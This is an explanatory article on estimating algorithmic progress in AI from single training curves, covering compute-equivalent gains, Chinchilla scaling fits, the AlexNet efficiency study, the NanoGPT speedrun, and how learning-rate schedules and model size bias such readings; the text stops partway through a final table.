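# Measuring algorithmic progress from single training runs: biases from learning-rate schedules and model size

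## What is algorithmic progress, and how can one training run be used to measure it?

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of performance. Better chips make each arithmetic operation cheaper, while algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations through better model design, training procedures or data, or a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The two kinds of gain multiply, so anyone who forecasts AI needs to estimate both. Algorithmic progress is the harder one to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the required compute halves about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Careful measurement takes many training runs, but a quicker method estimates progress from the training curve of a single run.

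### Training runs, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text and gives a probability for every possible continuation. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During a training run, the developer feeds the model batches of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. After each batch, the developer shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions, an update called a step.

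Loss is the model's average prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 3.26 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 26 for the right token, and a loss of 1.82 to about 1 in 6. A run's training curve plots its loss against steps, tokens or compute. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens.

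The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a large rate lowers the loss quickly but later makes the parameters overshoot and oscillate, while a small rate is stable but slow. Developers therefore change the rate during training, following a learning-rate schedule. They raise it from zero during a short warmup and later lower it, which is called decay. The most common schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve over the whole run, usually to a tenth of its peak. A newer schedule, warmup-stable-decay, keeps the rate flat for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

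Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the correction, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens uses about

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 124 million parameters (the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, from 2019) on 3.1 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

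### The compute-equivalent gain

A training recipe is everything the developer chooses, including the model design, optimizer, schedule and data. If an old recipe needs 7 × 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 2.3 × 10^18, the new recipe's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the old compute to the new, about 3.

The term comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who wanted a common unit for comparing improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they measure the performance of two models with the same compute C, one with the enhancement and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one, and divide C′ by C. They add that every model in the comparison should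 make the best possible use of its compute, so that C is the minimum needed for the performance it achieves. Otherwise the ratio reflects both the quality of a recipe and how much compute a particular run wasted.

Davidson and colleagues hold compute fixed for the new recipe and ask how much more compute the old recipe would need to match it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, instead holds loss fixed, so a gain of 2× lets a developer reach the same loss with half the compute. The two definitions give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale, and it may not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old recipe with compute C. A single multiplier gives the value of that function at only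 one C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the deliberately extreme example of an algorithm worth 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the same idea with a plot of capability against training compute. The new recipe shifts the old recipe's line to the left, and the length of the shift is the gain. Multiplying actual compute by the gain gives effective compute. In the example above, 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP used with the new recipe is equivalent to 7 × 10^18 FLOP used with the old one.

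Most individual gains are modest. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that frontier companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and once in a while about 10×. A 30% error in reading a curve is therefore larger than many of the improvements people want to measure.

### The loss formula and the compute-optimal frontier

To say what a run "should" have achieved with its compute, one needs a formula for loss. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and described the final loss of each by

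L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained model of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the added loss from stopping training after D tokens. Each term shrinks as its variable grows, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

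All worked examples use the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, because the original constants were inaccurate. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, at a ratio of 20.

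With a fixed budget C, more parameters mean fewer tokens. Here are three ways to spend the same 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 million | 6.2 billion | 0.94 | 0.54 | 3.30 |
| 124 million | 3.1 billion | 0.74 | 0.70 | 3.26 |
| 248 million | 1.6 billion | 0.58 | 0.90 | 3.30 |

The middle row is the compute-optimal one. At the best split, a 1% increase in N paid for by a 1% cut in D must leave the loss unchanged, and this happens when

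αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

For N = 124 million, the left side is 0.257, and solving for D gives about 3.1 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. Under these constants, the ratio falls slowly with scale and is about 18 at Chinchilla's budget, close to the rule of thumb of 20. A model is undersized, like the one in the top row, if it has fewer parameters than is optimal for the number of tokens it has seen.

Repeating the exercise at every budget traces the compute-optimal frontier, the lowest loss reachable with each amount of compute when the developer can choose the model size. With 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP, the lowest loss is 3.26. With three times as much compute it is 3.00, reached by a model of about 218 million parameters, and with ten times as much it is 2.77, reached by a model of about 404 million. When a model of fixed size is trained on more and more tokens, its loss matches the frontier at one amount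 of compute and is above it at all others.

The formula is accurate enough to show how a reading goes wrong and by roughly how much, but its constants are uncertain. The standard errors on α and β are about 0.02, and the one on B is 1293, more than half of B, probably because a change in β can largely offset a change in B. The advice on sizing is more reliable than the individual constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that its guidance held. The form of the equation is more open to question, since *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one with lower errors in most of its tests. A loss in nats per token also depends on the text and how it is tokenized, so the absolute values do not carry over to other datasets.

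"Compute-optimal" also has a narrow meaning. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train small models on far more text than this rule prescribes because small models cost less to run afterwards. Many real training curves therefore come from models that are deliberately smaller than the compute-optimal size.

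### Three ways to read a curve

The simplest way to estimate the gain from a new recipe is to find where its loss curve first reaches an old model's final loss, then divide the old run's total compute by the compute the new run had used up to that point. We call this the threshold method. For example, if the old 124-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 3.26 after 3.1 billion tokens, and a new recipe at the same size first reaches 3.26 after 1.55 billion, the estimated gain is a factor of 2.

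Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) did this with small copies of GPT-2 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained a baseline for 50,000 steps, noted its final validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training), and counted the steps each modified model took to reach it. With three modifications together, a model of about 50 million parameters reached the baseline's loss after about 14,400 steps, a gain of 3.48×. At about 110 million parameters, the same modifications gave a gain of 1.80×. Some modified models never reached the baseline's final loss, so Sanderson and colleagues took each one's lowest loss and found when the baseline had passed it. One such variant, sparse attention, scored 0.515× in the smaller model, meaning it needed nearly twice the baseline's compute.

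Researchers were fixing a level of performance and tracking the fall in compute needed to reach it before they applied this method to language models. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used it for image recognition, with the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, as the target. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest described in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, also fixes a level of performance. Entrants try to bring a 124-million-parameter model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, and every record comes with its training curve.

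Often, though, two runs have used the same compute and simply ended at different losses. The slope method converts that difference into a compute factor by asking how much extra compute the old run would have needed to close the gap, judging by how steeply its curve was falling. If the loss falls by s for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and the new recipe ends lower by ΔL, then

gain ≈ exp(ΔL/s).

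For one model of fixed size, compute grows in proportion to tokens, and the loss formula gives s = βB/D^β. For the 124-million-parameter model at 3.1 billion tokens that is 0.257, so a new recipe that ends 0.10 nats lower has an estimated gain of exp(0.10/0.257), or about 1.48. An analyst without the formula would measure the slope on the plot. Over the last doubling, from 1.55 to 3.1 billion tokens, the loss drops by 0.20, and this average slope gives 1.41 instead. Extending the curve forward by the formula, rather than along a straight line, gives 1.52. So the choice of stretch already moves the answer by several per cent, even on a perfectly smooth curve. (The arithmetic also treats the formula, which describes finished runs, as if it traced the course of one.)

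Both methods compare the runs at a single point. Comparing the whole curves keeps more of the information. The gain at each loss is the compute the old run needed to reach it divided by the compute the new run needed. If the new run needs half the compute at a loss of 4.0 and a third of it at 3.3, the gain is growing along the run, which a single threshold would not show. Gundlach and colleagues carried out a fuller version, with several model sizes for each recipe. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, its predecessor, using models of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. From each design's training curves they kept the points with the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law through them. The horizontal distance between the two fitted lines was 7.9× at an adjusted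 loss of 3.4 and 29× at 2.5, so the measured gain depends on the loss level chosen.

### Why people settle for one run

Gundlach and colleagues could do many runs because their models were tiny. Models near the state of the art can take weeks or months to train, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a model of that size only once. Suppose a laboratory wants to locate the frontier for one recipe up to a compute budget C, and trains five model sizes at each of four budgets, C, C/3, C/9 and C/27. This takes about 7.4 C of compute, or nearly 15 C for two recipes. The threshold method takes at most C if the old model's final loss is already known, and no new training if the new model's loss curve has also been published.

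Outsiders have even fewer options, because they cannot rerun a company's model at other sizes and often have only a single published curve. They can still use curves that already exist. OpenAI, presenting the work of Hernandez and Brown, called efficiency gains "a particularly meaningful slice of the learning curves that all experiments generate".

Measuring algorithmic progress from a single training run can introduce two biases. First, if the learning rate has not finished decaying at the point of comparison, the loss there differs from the loss of a run planned to end at that point. Luo and colleagues warn that applying a law for final losses to intermediate steps introduces bias for this reason. Second, if the model is too small for the compute used by the point of comparison, its curve has left the compute-optimal frontier, and the compute factor read from it is no longer the ratio of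 minimum compute requirements that defines the gain.

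## Which estimates of algorithmic progress rest on single runs?

Most data on algorithmic progress comes from analyses of published papers, as Hans Gundlach notes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. A smaller group of estimates uses training curves from a single run of each recipe, or from a few repeats of that run. These include OpenAI's 2020 study of image recognition and Gundlach's own 2026 analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun. In the OpenAI study, the newer models passed the target early in a long run, before most of the learning-rate decay. Speedrun contestants plan each run to finish at the target, so the schedule can distort the result much less.

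### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet at labeling photographs in the ImageNet benchmark. They trained AlexNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images. The target was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of test images for which the right label was among its five best guesses.

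They then trained newer designs, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and noted the epoch at which each one first equalled AlexNet. They did not plan the runs to stop there. The schedule covered 90 epochs for every model they trained themselves, so each crossing is a reading from partway through a run. To get the compute, they multiplied the operations per image by the images per epoch and by the number of epochs to the crossing. These are the models that held the efficiency record in turn, with dates from OpenAI's summary of the work:

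| Model | Date | Epochs to AlexNet's accuracy | Compute (10^15 FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 266 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 61 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 24 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 13 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 11 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 6.0 | 44× |

(The paper labels its compute column "teraflop/s-days", but the numbers only make sense in units of 10^15 FLOP, which also agrees with the 3.1 teraflop/s-days that OpenAI lists for AlexNet.)

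The required compute fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law at its original rate would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

The learning-rate schedule had a large effect on these readings. AlexNet kept its original schedule, which cuts the rate by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs. When Hernandez and Brown first trained the newer designs with a stepped schedule, many of them reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just after the first drop. Because the timing of the drop was determining the result, they smoothed the schedule for all the other models, keeping a total reduction of 1,000-fold. This often raised the models' measured efficiency by 2–4× but did not meaningfully change their final performance. With the smooth schedule, ResNet-50 reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 8 and ResNet-18 at epoch 15. If both had previously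 reached it at epoch 31, the change of schedule alone raised their measured efficiency by factors of 3.9 and 2.1.

Smoothing reduces the distortion but probably leaves some of it. If the learning rate falls by the same proportion every epoch and ends 1,000 times lower at epoch 90, it has not even halved by epoch 8. The comparison is then between an AlexNet with a fully decayed learning rate and a newer model still training near its peak rate. A run planned to end at AlexNet's accuracy could finish its decay by that point, and would probably need fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown make a similar point about tuning in general: only AlexNet had settings chosen for AlexNet-level accuracy, so tuning the newer models for that target could only increase their gains. If such tuning halved EfficientNet's compute, the total gain would be 88×, and the halving time would fall from 16 months to about 13.5.

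Single runs can also overstate progress. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped at epoch 62, the efficiency gain would have been 30× instead of 44×, lengthening the halving time to about 18 months. The old model's final result is a fair target only if the old run didn't waste compute reaching it, and the last part of a long run improves the result very little.

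The EfficientNet figure is also less robust than the others. Mingxing Tan, one of the model's creators, trained it for Hernandez and Brown, sending them points from its learning curves and running an extra experiment with one epoch of warmup instead of the usual five. With five, the learning rate would still have been rising at epoch 4. Because the count is in whole epochs, one more epoch would have cut the gain from 44× to 35×.

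Model size also matters, and the risk here was mainly that models were too large for the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found that shrinking ResNet-50 to suit AlexNet-level accuracy improved its efficiency 2.1×, while ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0 were already close to the right size. In the extreme case, VGG-11 ended at 86.8% accuracy, well above AlexNet, but needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's level.

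To test whether the choice of target drove the result, OpenAI repeated the exercise at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, and found a 10-fold gain with a halving time of 17 months. This is close to the 16 months found with the original target, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI's table lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for the EfficientNet model that matched it, a ratio of about 23 rather than 10.

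Hernandez and Brown thought that 44× was probably an underestimate, mainly because it starts from AlexNet and so leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. This reason is unrelated to learning-rate schedules. They also multiplied the 25× gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. They call this calculation more speculative than the rest of the paper. Any error in reading the curves carries over to the product.

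### Translation and games

For other tasks, Hernandez and Brown relied on figures from existing runs. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system for translating English into French, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The base version of the Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP three years later, and its creators said that it had passed Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through. The gain is therefore

4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61.

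Dividing by the compute of the whole Transformer run gives only 12×, which is too low because the Transformer finished with a better score than Seq2Seq. The gap between 12× and 61× shows how much the estimate depends on locating the crossing. A similar calculation for GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, puts the crossing 68% of the way through a larger Transformer's run and gives 9×, compared with 6× for the whole run.

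The comparison for Go has the same form. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute in total than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and matched its strength after 390,000 of 700,000 training steps. The compute needed to reach that strength therefore fell by a factor of about 8 (4.4 × 700,000/390,000) in roughly one year.

OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, is a weaker comparison. OpenAI trained a new version from scratch two months after the original beat the world champions, and the new version reached the same skill with 5 times less compute. The original had trained for ten months while the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, so some of its compute went into adapting to those changes. Hernandez and Brown could not say how much.

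Taken at face value, the two games give halving times of 4 months and 25 days. Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing these with the image result, because each covers a short period and mostly reflects the work of one research group. A group that returns to its own system can remove waste it already knows about, which is easier than finding a better method in a field that many groups have worked on for years.

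### The NanoGPT speedrun

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model with llm.c, a compact training program. The run processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model's loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, became the contest's target.

Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's documentation from February 2025, lists three rules. Contestants may not change the stream of training or validation tokens, must reach a mean validation loss of 3.28 or lower, and may not use certain extra compiler settings. Otherwise "anything and everything is fair game". The organisers enforced the rule on tokens when they left a 2.77-minute run out of the official records because it used a different tokenizer.

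That list sets no limit on model size. An earlier version of the documentation, also on Ecosyste.ms, defined the task as training a model with 124 million active parameters, meaning parameters used to process each token. Gundlach gives the same number as the limit for the main track, with minor variation. Model size has therefore stayed roughly fixed while the amount of training data has fallen. The February 2025 record used 0.73 billion tokens, or about 6 per parameter, compared with about 81 per parameter in Karpathy's run.

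Randomness in training makes loss vary a little between runs of the same program, so contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the mean loss meets the target. This rule is strict because many records improve on the last by only a few per cent. With the slope of 0.257 from the worked example of the 124-million-parameter model, a 2% saving in compute corresponds to a loss difference of only 0.005 nats. A speedrun record therefore rests on several runs, but all at one model size and one training length.

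The documentation links a public log for every early record except the one that introduced Muon, a new optimizer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, values the contest because its many contributors have built a rich history of progress.

Tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, which encode the order of tokens, brought the record time down to 31.4 minutes in June 2024. Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes in October, and by January 2025 it was about 3 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record plateaued until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. According to *Aster* (2026), an AI system of that name later cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level chip code.

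The contest's incentives prevent most of the schedule problem. A contestant chooses the number of steps and the shape of the decay in advance, and the clock covers the whole run. If a run passed 3.28 while its learning rate was still high, the contestant could set a faster record by shortening the schedule and finishing the decay sooner. Several records include changes of this kind, such as one in January 2025 that lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero, alongside other changes. The winning time therefore approximates the least compute the recipe needs to reach 3.28 at that model size, which is close to what the definition of a compute-equivalent gain requires.

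### From record times to an annual rate

Gundlach used these records to estimate algorithmic progress with the dataset and model size held fixed. He found a total gain of roughly 30×, or about 1.6× a year. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a factor of 28, which works out to 1.61× a year over seven years.

The seven-year period needs justification because the contest began only in 2024. Gundlach starts in 2019 because Karpathy's run reproduced a model from that year, and he treats the speedrun as a proxy for progress since then on GPT-2-style models. This is reasonable for techniques that researchers had published before the contest and contestants then adopted, but less so for Muon, which came out of speedrunning. Over the 21 months or so in which contestants set the records, the same factor of 28 would be nearly 7× a year. Schedule errors matter much less: if the total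 were wrong by 30%, the seven-year rate would move only from 1.61× to about 1.67× or 1.55× a year.

Record times also include gains that do not reduce the number of operations, such as better use of the chips. Gundlach used the AI tools Claude and Codex to estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record, and concluded that savings in FLOP account for nearly all of the speed-up, with everything else contributing about 1.1× over the contest's lifetime. That 1.1× may be somewhat low. In the record table on Ecosyste.ms, spreading Muon's overhead across the chips cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes, and a software upgrade alone then cut it to 12.0, a combined speed-up of 1.27×. Both figures can be right if other changes used the chips less well and cancelled part of this gain, but the split between algorithms and software is only approximate.

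Part of the total speedup also reflects a poorly tuned baseline rather than algorithmic progress. The step from 45 to 31.4 minutes, a factor of 1.43, came partly from tuning the learning rate, which anyone could have done in 2019. Even if the whole step came from tuning, excluding it would only lower the annual rate to 1.53×.

The contest also has a medium track, based on a model with 350 million parameters. Gundlach found similar gains on both tracks, though they were slightly larger in the smaller models. This is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because most of the medium track's progress came from adopting the small track's innovations essentially all at once, and the models differ in size by less than a factor of three.

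A larger jump in size is more informative. When contestants scaled the recipe of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5× gain, smaller than the 3.4× and 3.8× of the small-track records of the same day. The comparison is loose because the measures differ, but it fits the contest's statement that some of its methods are unlikely to scale.

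Gundlach says that the speedrun benchmark suffers from hacking and does not capture effects that grow with scale, and some of the gains may be tricks that work only at one model size. He calls his rate "suspiciously close" to the 1.58× a year that he and his colleagues had found for models of about 10^18 FLOP between 2012 and 2023. The earlier figure includes the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which the speedrun leaves out. For 2019 to 2023, where the two estimates overlap, the earlier experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. He suspects that the speedrun is over-optimised for its target and that the earlier work missed some innovations.

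Neither figure includes gains from better data. Adding a rough allowance for these gains raises the speedrun total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. This is closer to the 2.8× a year implied by Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time, but the allowance is based mostly on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

### Where each reading falls in the schedule

A loss read partway through a run usually understates what the recipe could have achieved with the compute used so far. Hägele and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training*, explain that a cosine schedule has this effect because much of the improvement in loss comes from the decay itself. If the old model's result comes from the end of its run and the new model's from the middle, the new recipe looks worse than it is. The estimates compare as follows:

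| Estimate | Gain | Old model | New model | Likely schedule error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 44× | End of run | Crossing at epoch 4 | Large; gain too low |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 61× and 9× | Finished system | Crossing at 20% and 68% of the run | Gain probably too low |
| Hernandez and Brown, Go | 8× | Finished system | Crossing at 56% of the run | Gain probably too low |
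| Sanderson and colleagues, small GPT-2 copies | 3.48× and 1.80× | End of 50,000 steps | Crossing (near step 14,400 in the smaller model) | Gain too low if decay was still to come |
| Gundlach, speedrun | About 30× | End of run | End of run | Small |

The error changes direction when the new model never reaches the old one's final loss, as with sparse attention in Sanderson and colleagues' tests. The mid-run reading then comes from the baseline, and a baseline run planned to end at that mid-run loss would probably have reached it sooner. Sparse attention's score of 0.515× is therefore, if anything, too high.

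Small changes to the speedrun's rules can also mean that a run is scored before its learning-rate schedule ends. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses a version for AI agents in which a script halts training at the first step with a loss of 3.28 or lower and records the step count, which is 3,325 for the baseline. How much the schedule can bias that score depends on how much learning-rate decay remains at that step. The grader in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) stops any run after 1,500 seconds and scores it on the loss it has reached, regardless of where it is in the schedule.

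Anyone who reuses the speedrun's public logs can make the same mistake. Contestants tune their learning-rate schedules to reach a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible, so the time to 3.28 is a fair measure of the recipe. The same run passes 3.5 before the learning rate has finished decaying, and a contestant aiming for 3.5 would have planned a shorter run. The ratio of two records' times to 3.5 therefore depends on their schedules as well as their algorithms.

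## How does the learning-rate schedule distort a training curve?

When a developer lowers the learning rate, the loss drops, often within a short stretch of the run, so the height of a training curve depends partly on how far the run is through its schedule. An analyst who knows where each model is in its schedule can usually tell the direction of the resulting error.

### Why the loss falls with the learning rate

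Each training step uses a small random sample of the training data, so every update is partly noise. At a large learning rate, the noise keeps moving the parameters back and forth around a region of low loss. Smaller steps let them settle into it. The tutorial *Learning Rate Scheduling* demonstrates this with a small image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures. One run kept a constant rate for 100,000 steps, and others lowered it linearly to zero over 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. Decay consistently helped, even though a search had picked the best constant rate. In another test, cutting the rate tenfold a quarter of the way through training brought a quick gain but slowed learning from then on.

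A large learning rate is useful even while it keeps the loss high. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* by comparing the loss to a river valley. The loss rises steeply up the sides of the valley and falls gently along the river at the bottom. Large steps bounce the model between the hillsides but also carry it quickly downstream. The loss has a river part, which measures underlying progress, and a hill part, which comes from the model's height above the river.

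Their simplest example has two parameters and the loss

L(x, y) = γx²/2 − y,

where x is the position across the valley, y the distance downstream and γ the steepness of the sides. With learning rate η, each step moves the model downstream by η and lowers the river part by the same amount. Across the valley, each step pulls the model a fraction ηγ of the way back to the river and adds a random kick with standard deviation ησ, where σ measures the noise. The pull and the kicks balance when the average of x² is about ησ²/(2γ), which makes the average hill part about ησ²/4. So, as long as the rate changes slowly,

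loss ≈ starting loss − (sum of all learning rates so far) + (σ²/4) × (current learning rate).

A run's progress depends on every learning rate it has used, while its excess loss depends only on the current rate. Cutting the rate therefore removes excess loss quickly and gives up little of the progress already made. Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many parameters. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue and Wang, 2024) fits a formula that predicts loss under any schedule, and the formula has much the same two components.

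To test the picture on a real model, Wen and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. They then measured the loss along a straight line in parameter space between the checkpoints at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as it would if the two checkpoints lay on opposite hillsides. They also trained from the 20-billion checkpoint for 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. On the line from that checkpoint to the decayed model, the loss fell smoothly, which fits a walk down one hillside. Hägele and colleagues found the same smooth descent between checkpoints from before and after a decay.

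Wen and colleagues also suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. Some tokens are almost certain given the text before them, while others are open, such as the word after "I am". For an open token, the model must learn a spread of probabilities, and large steps keep disturbing those probabilities. They built a toy language of cities and residents' names, in which nearly everyone in some cities shares a name and names in other cities vary. Their mathematical analysis shows that the cities with varied names produce the steeper directions. When they trained GPT-2 further on this language, decaying the learning rate helped more in the cities with more varied names, though the correlation was modest (0.388). On the predictable cities, the model trained at a constant rate did slightly better than the one trained with decay.

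The river-valley theory simplifies a great deal. Its river has one dimension, and the proofs about noisy updates assume that the river is straight and that the noise acts only across it. But a different line of theory also predicts the drop. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds that an upper bound on the loss, derived for bowl-shaped functions, also falls suddenly during the decay. The important conclusion for measurement is that a high learning rate temporarily raises the loss, whether or not real losses look like river valleys.

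### Halfway through a long run

Suppose two models of the same size are trained on cosine schedules, one planned for 100,000 steps and the other for 50,000. At step 50,000, they have used the same compute. If both schedules end at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the long run is then at 55% of its peak and the short run is at 10%. By the two-part account, the long run's excess is 5.5 times as large as the short run's.

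The long run's learning rate has averaged 84% of the peak so far, against 55% for the short run, so the long run has travelled about 1.5 times as far down the river. Its loss is worse only if its additional excess loss outweighs this extra progress.

Hägele and colleagues trained a model with cosine schedules of several lengths. At each step count they examined, the schedule that ended there gave the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported the same pattern for Chinchilla.

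A short decay can bring the loss of a constant-rate run close to that of a cosine run. Wen and colleagues trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters at a high constant rate, with brief decays ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. The loss was well above that of a cosine run before each decay, but ended within 0.006 nats of a separate cosine run planned for that length. The undecayed model had therefore learned about as much as the decayed one, but its loss did not yet reflect this.

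### How large is the gap?

The evidence for the gap's direction is better than the evidence for its size. Hägele and colleagues show the gap in plots but give no figures for it. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied only finished runs because intermediate checkpoints, whose learning rate has not finished decaying, may score lower on test tasks. The average accuracy of their 1-billion-parameter models on a set of reasoning and common-sense tasks rose from roughly 46% after 20 billion tokens to 52% after 80 billion, or about 3 points per doubling. At that pace, a checkpoint that scored one point lower because its learning rate had not finished decaying would look as if it had trained on about 20% fewer tokens than it had.

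For loss, the slope method turns a gap of δ nats into a compute factor of about exp(δ/s), where s is the slope of the curve. For the 124-million-parameter model at its optimum, a gap of 0.05 nats reads as exp(0.05/0.257), or about 1.2×. On longer runs the curve is flatter, and the same gap corresponds to much more compute:

| Tokens so far | Slope s | Compute factor for a gap of 0.05 nats |
|---|---|---|
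| 3.1 billion | 0.257 | 1.2× |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 2.0× |
| 1 trillion | 0.031 | 5.0× |

(The slopes come from the loss formula. The last figure is rough, because a straight line is a poor guide to a curve over a fivefold change in compute.)

Measured differences between schedules can be similarly large. Wen and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with two different schedules. One run used two full cosine cycles, so the rate rose again after the first. The other kept the rate high except for two short decays. Both ended at a low rate, but the first run's loss was 0.04 nats higher. Using the slope in the table, that difference would appear as a factor of about 1.7, even though the runs otherwise had the same recipe, data and compute.

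Even a finished run can retain some excess loss, because the usual cosine schedule stops at a tenth of its peak learning rate. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, about 49 billion tokens in all, and lowered the rate linearly to zero. The model reached a lower loss than it did after 200 tokens per parameter with the rate ending at a tenth of its peak. The change of schedule alone therefore reduced the compute needed to reach that loss by a factor of at least 2.5. An analyst who compared a new recipe that decays to zero with an old one that stops at 10% would attribute this factor to whatever else had changed. The gain is arguably real algorithmic progress, since the schedule is part of the recipe, but anyone could apply the same schedule to the old model.

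Benchmark scores do not always follow the loss. Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that a cosine schedule ending at zero scored 45.9 on a group of standard benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for one ending at 10% of the peak learning rate. In their other runs, lower final rates had improved the loss. The difference in scores is small, but it means that a loss correction in nats does not automatically apply to comparisons of benchmark scores.

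### Which way the error goes

Suppose a new recipe has a true gain of 2×. The old 124-million-parameter model finishes at a loss of 3.26 after 3.1 billion tokens, and a finished run of the new recipe would need 1.55 billion. Suppose also that an unfinished schedule adds 0.05 nats to the loss wherever the analyst reads the curve. The threshold method then gives these results:

| What the analyst compares | Error | Worked example |
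|---|---|---|
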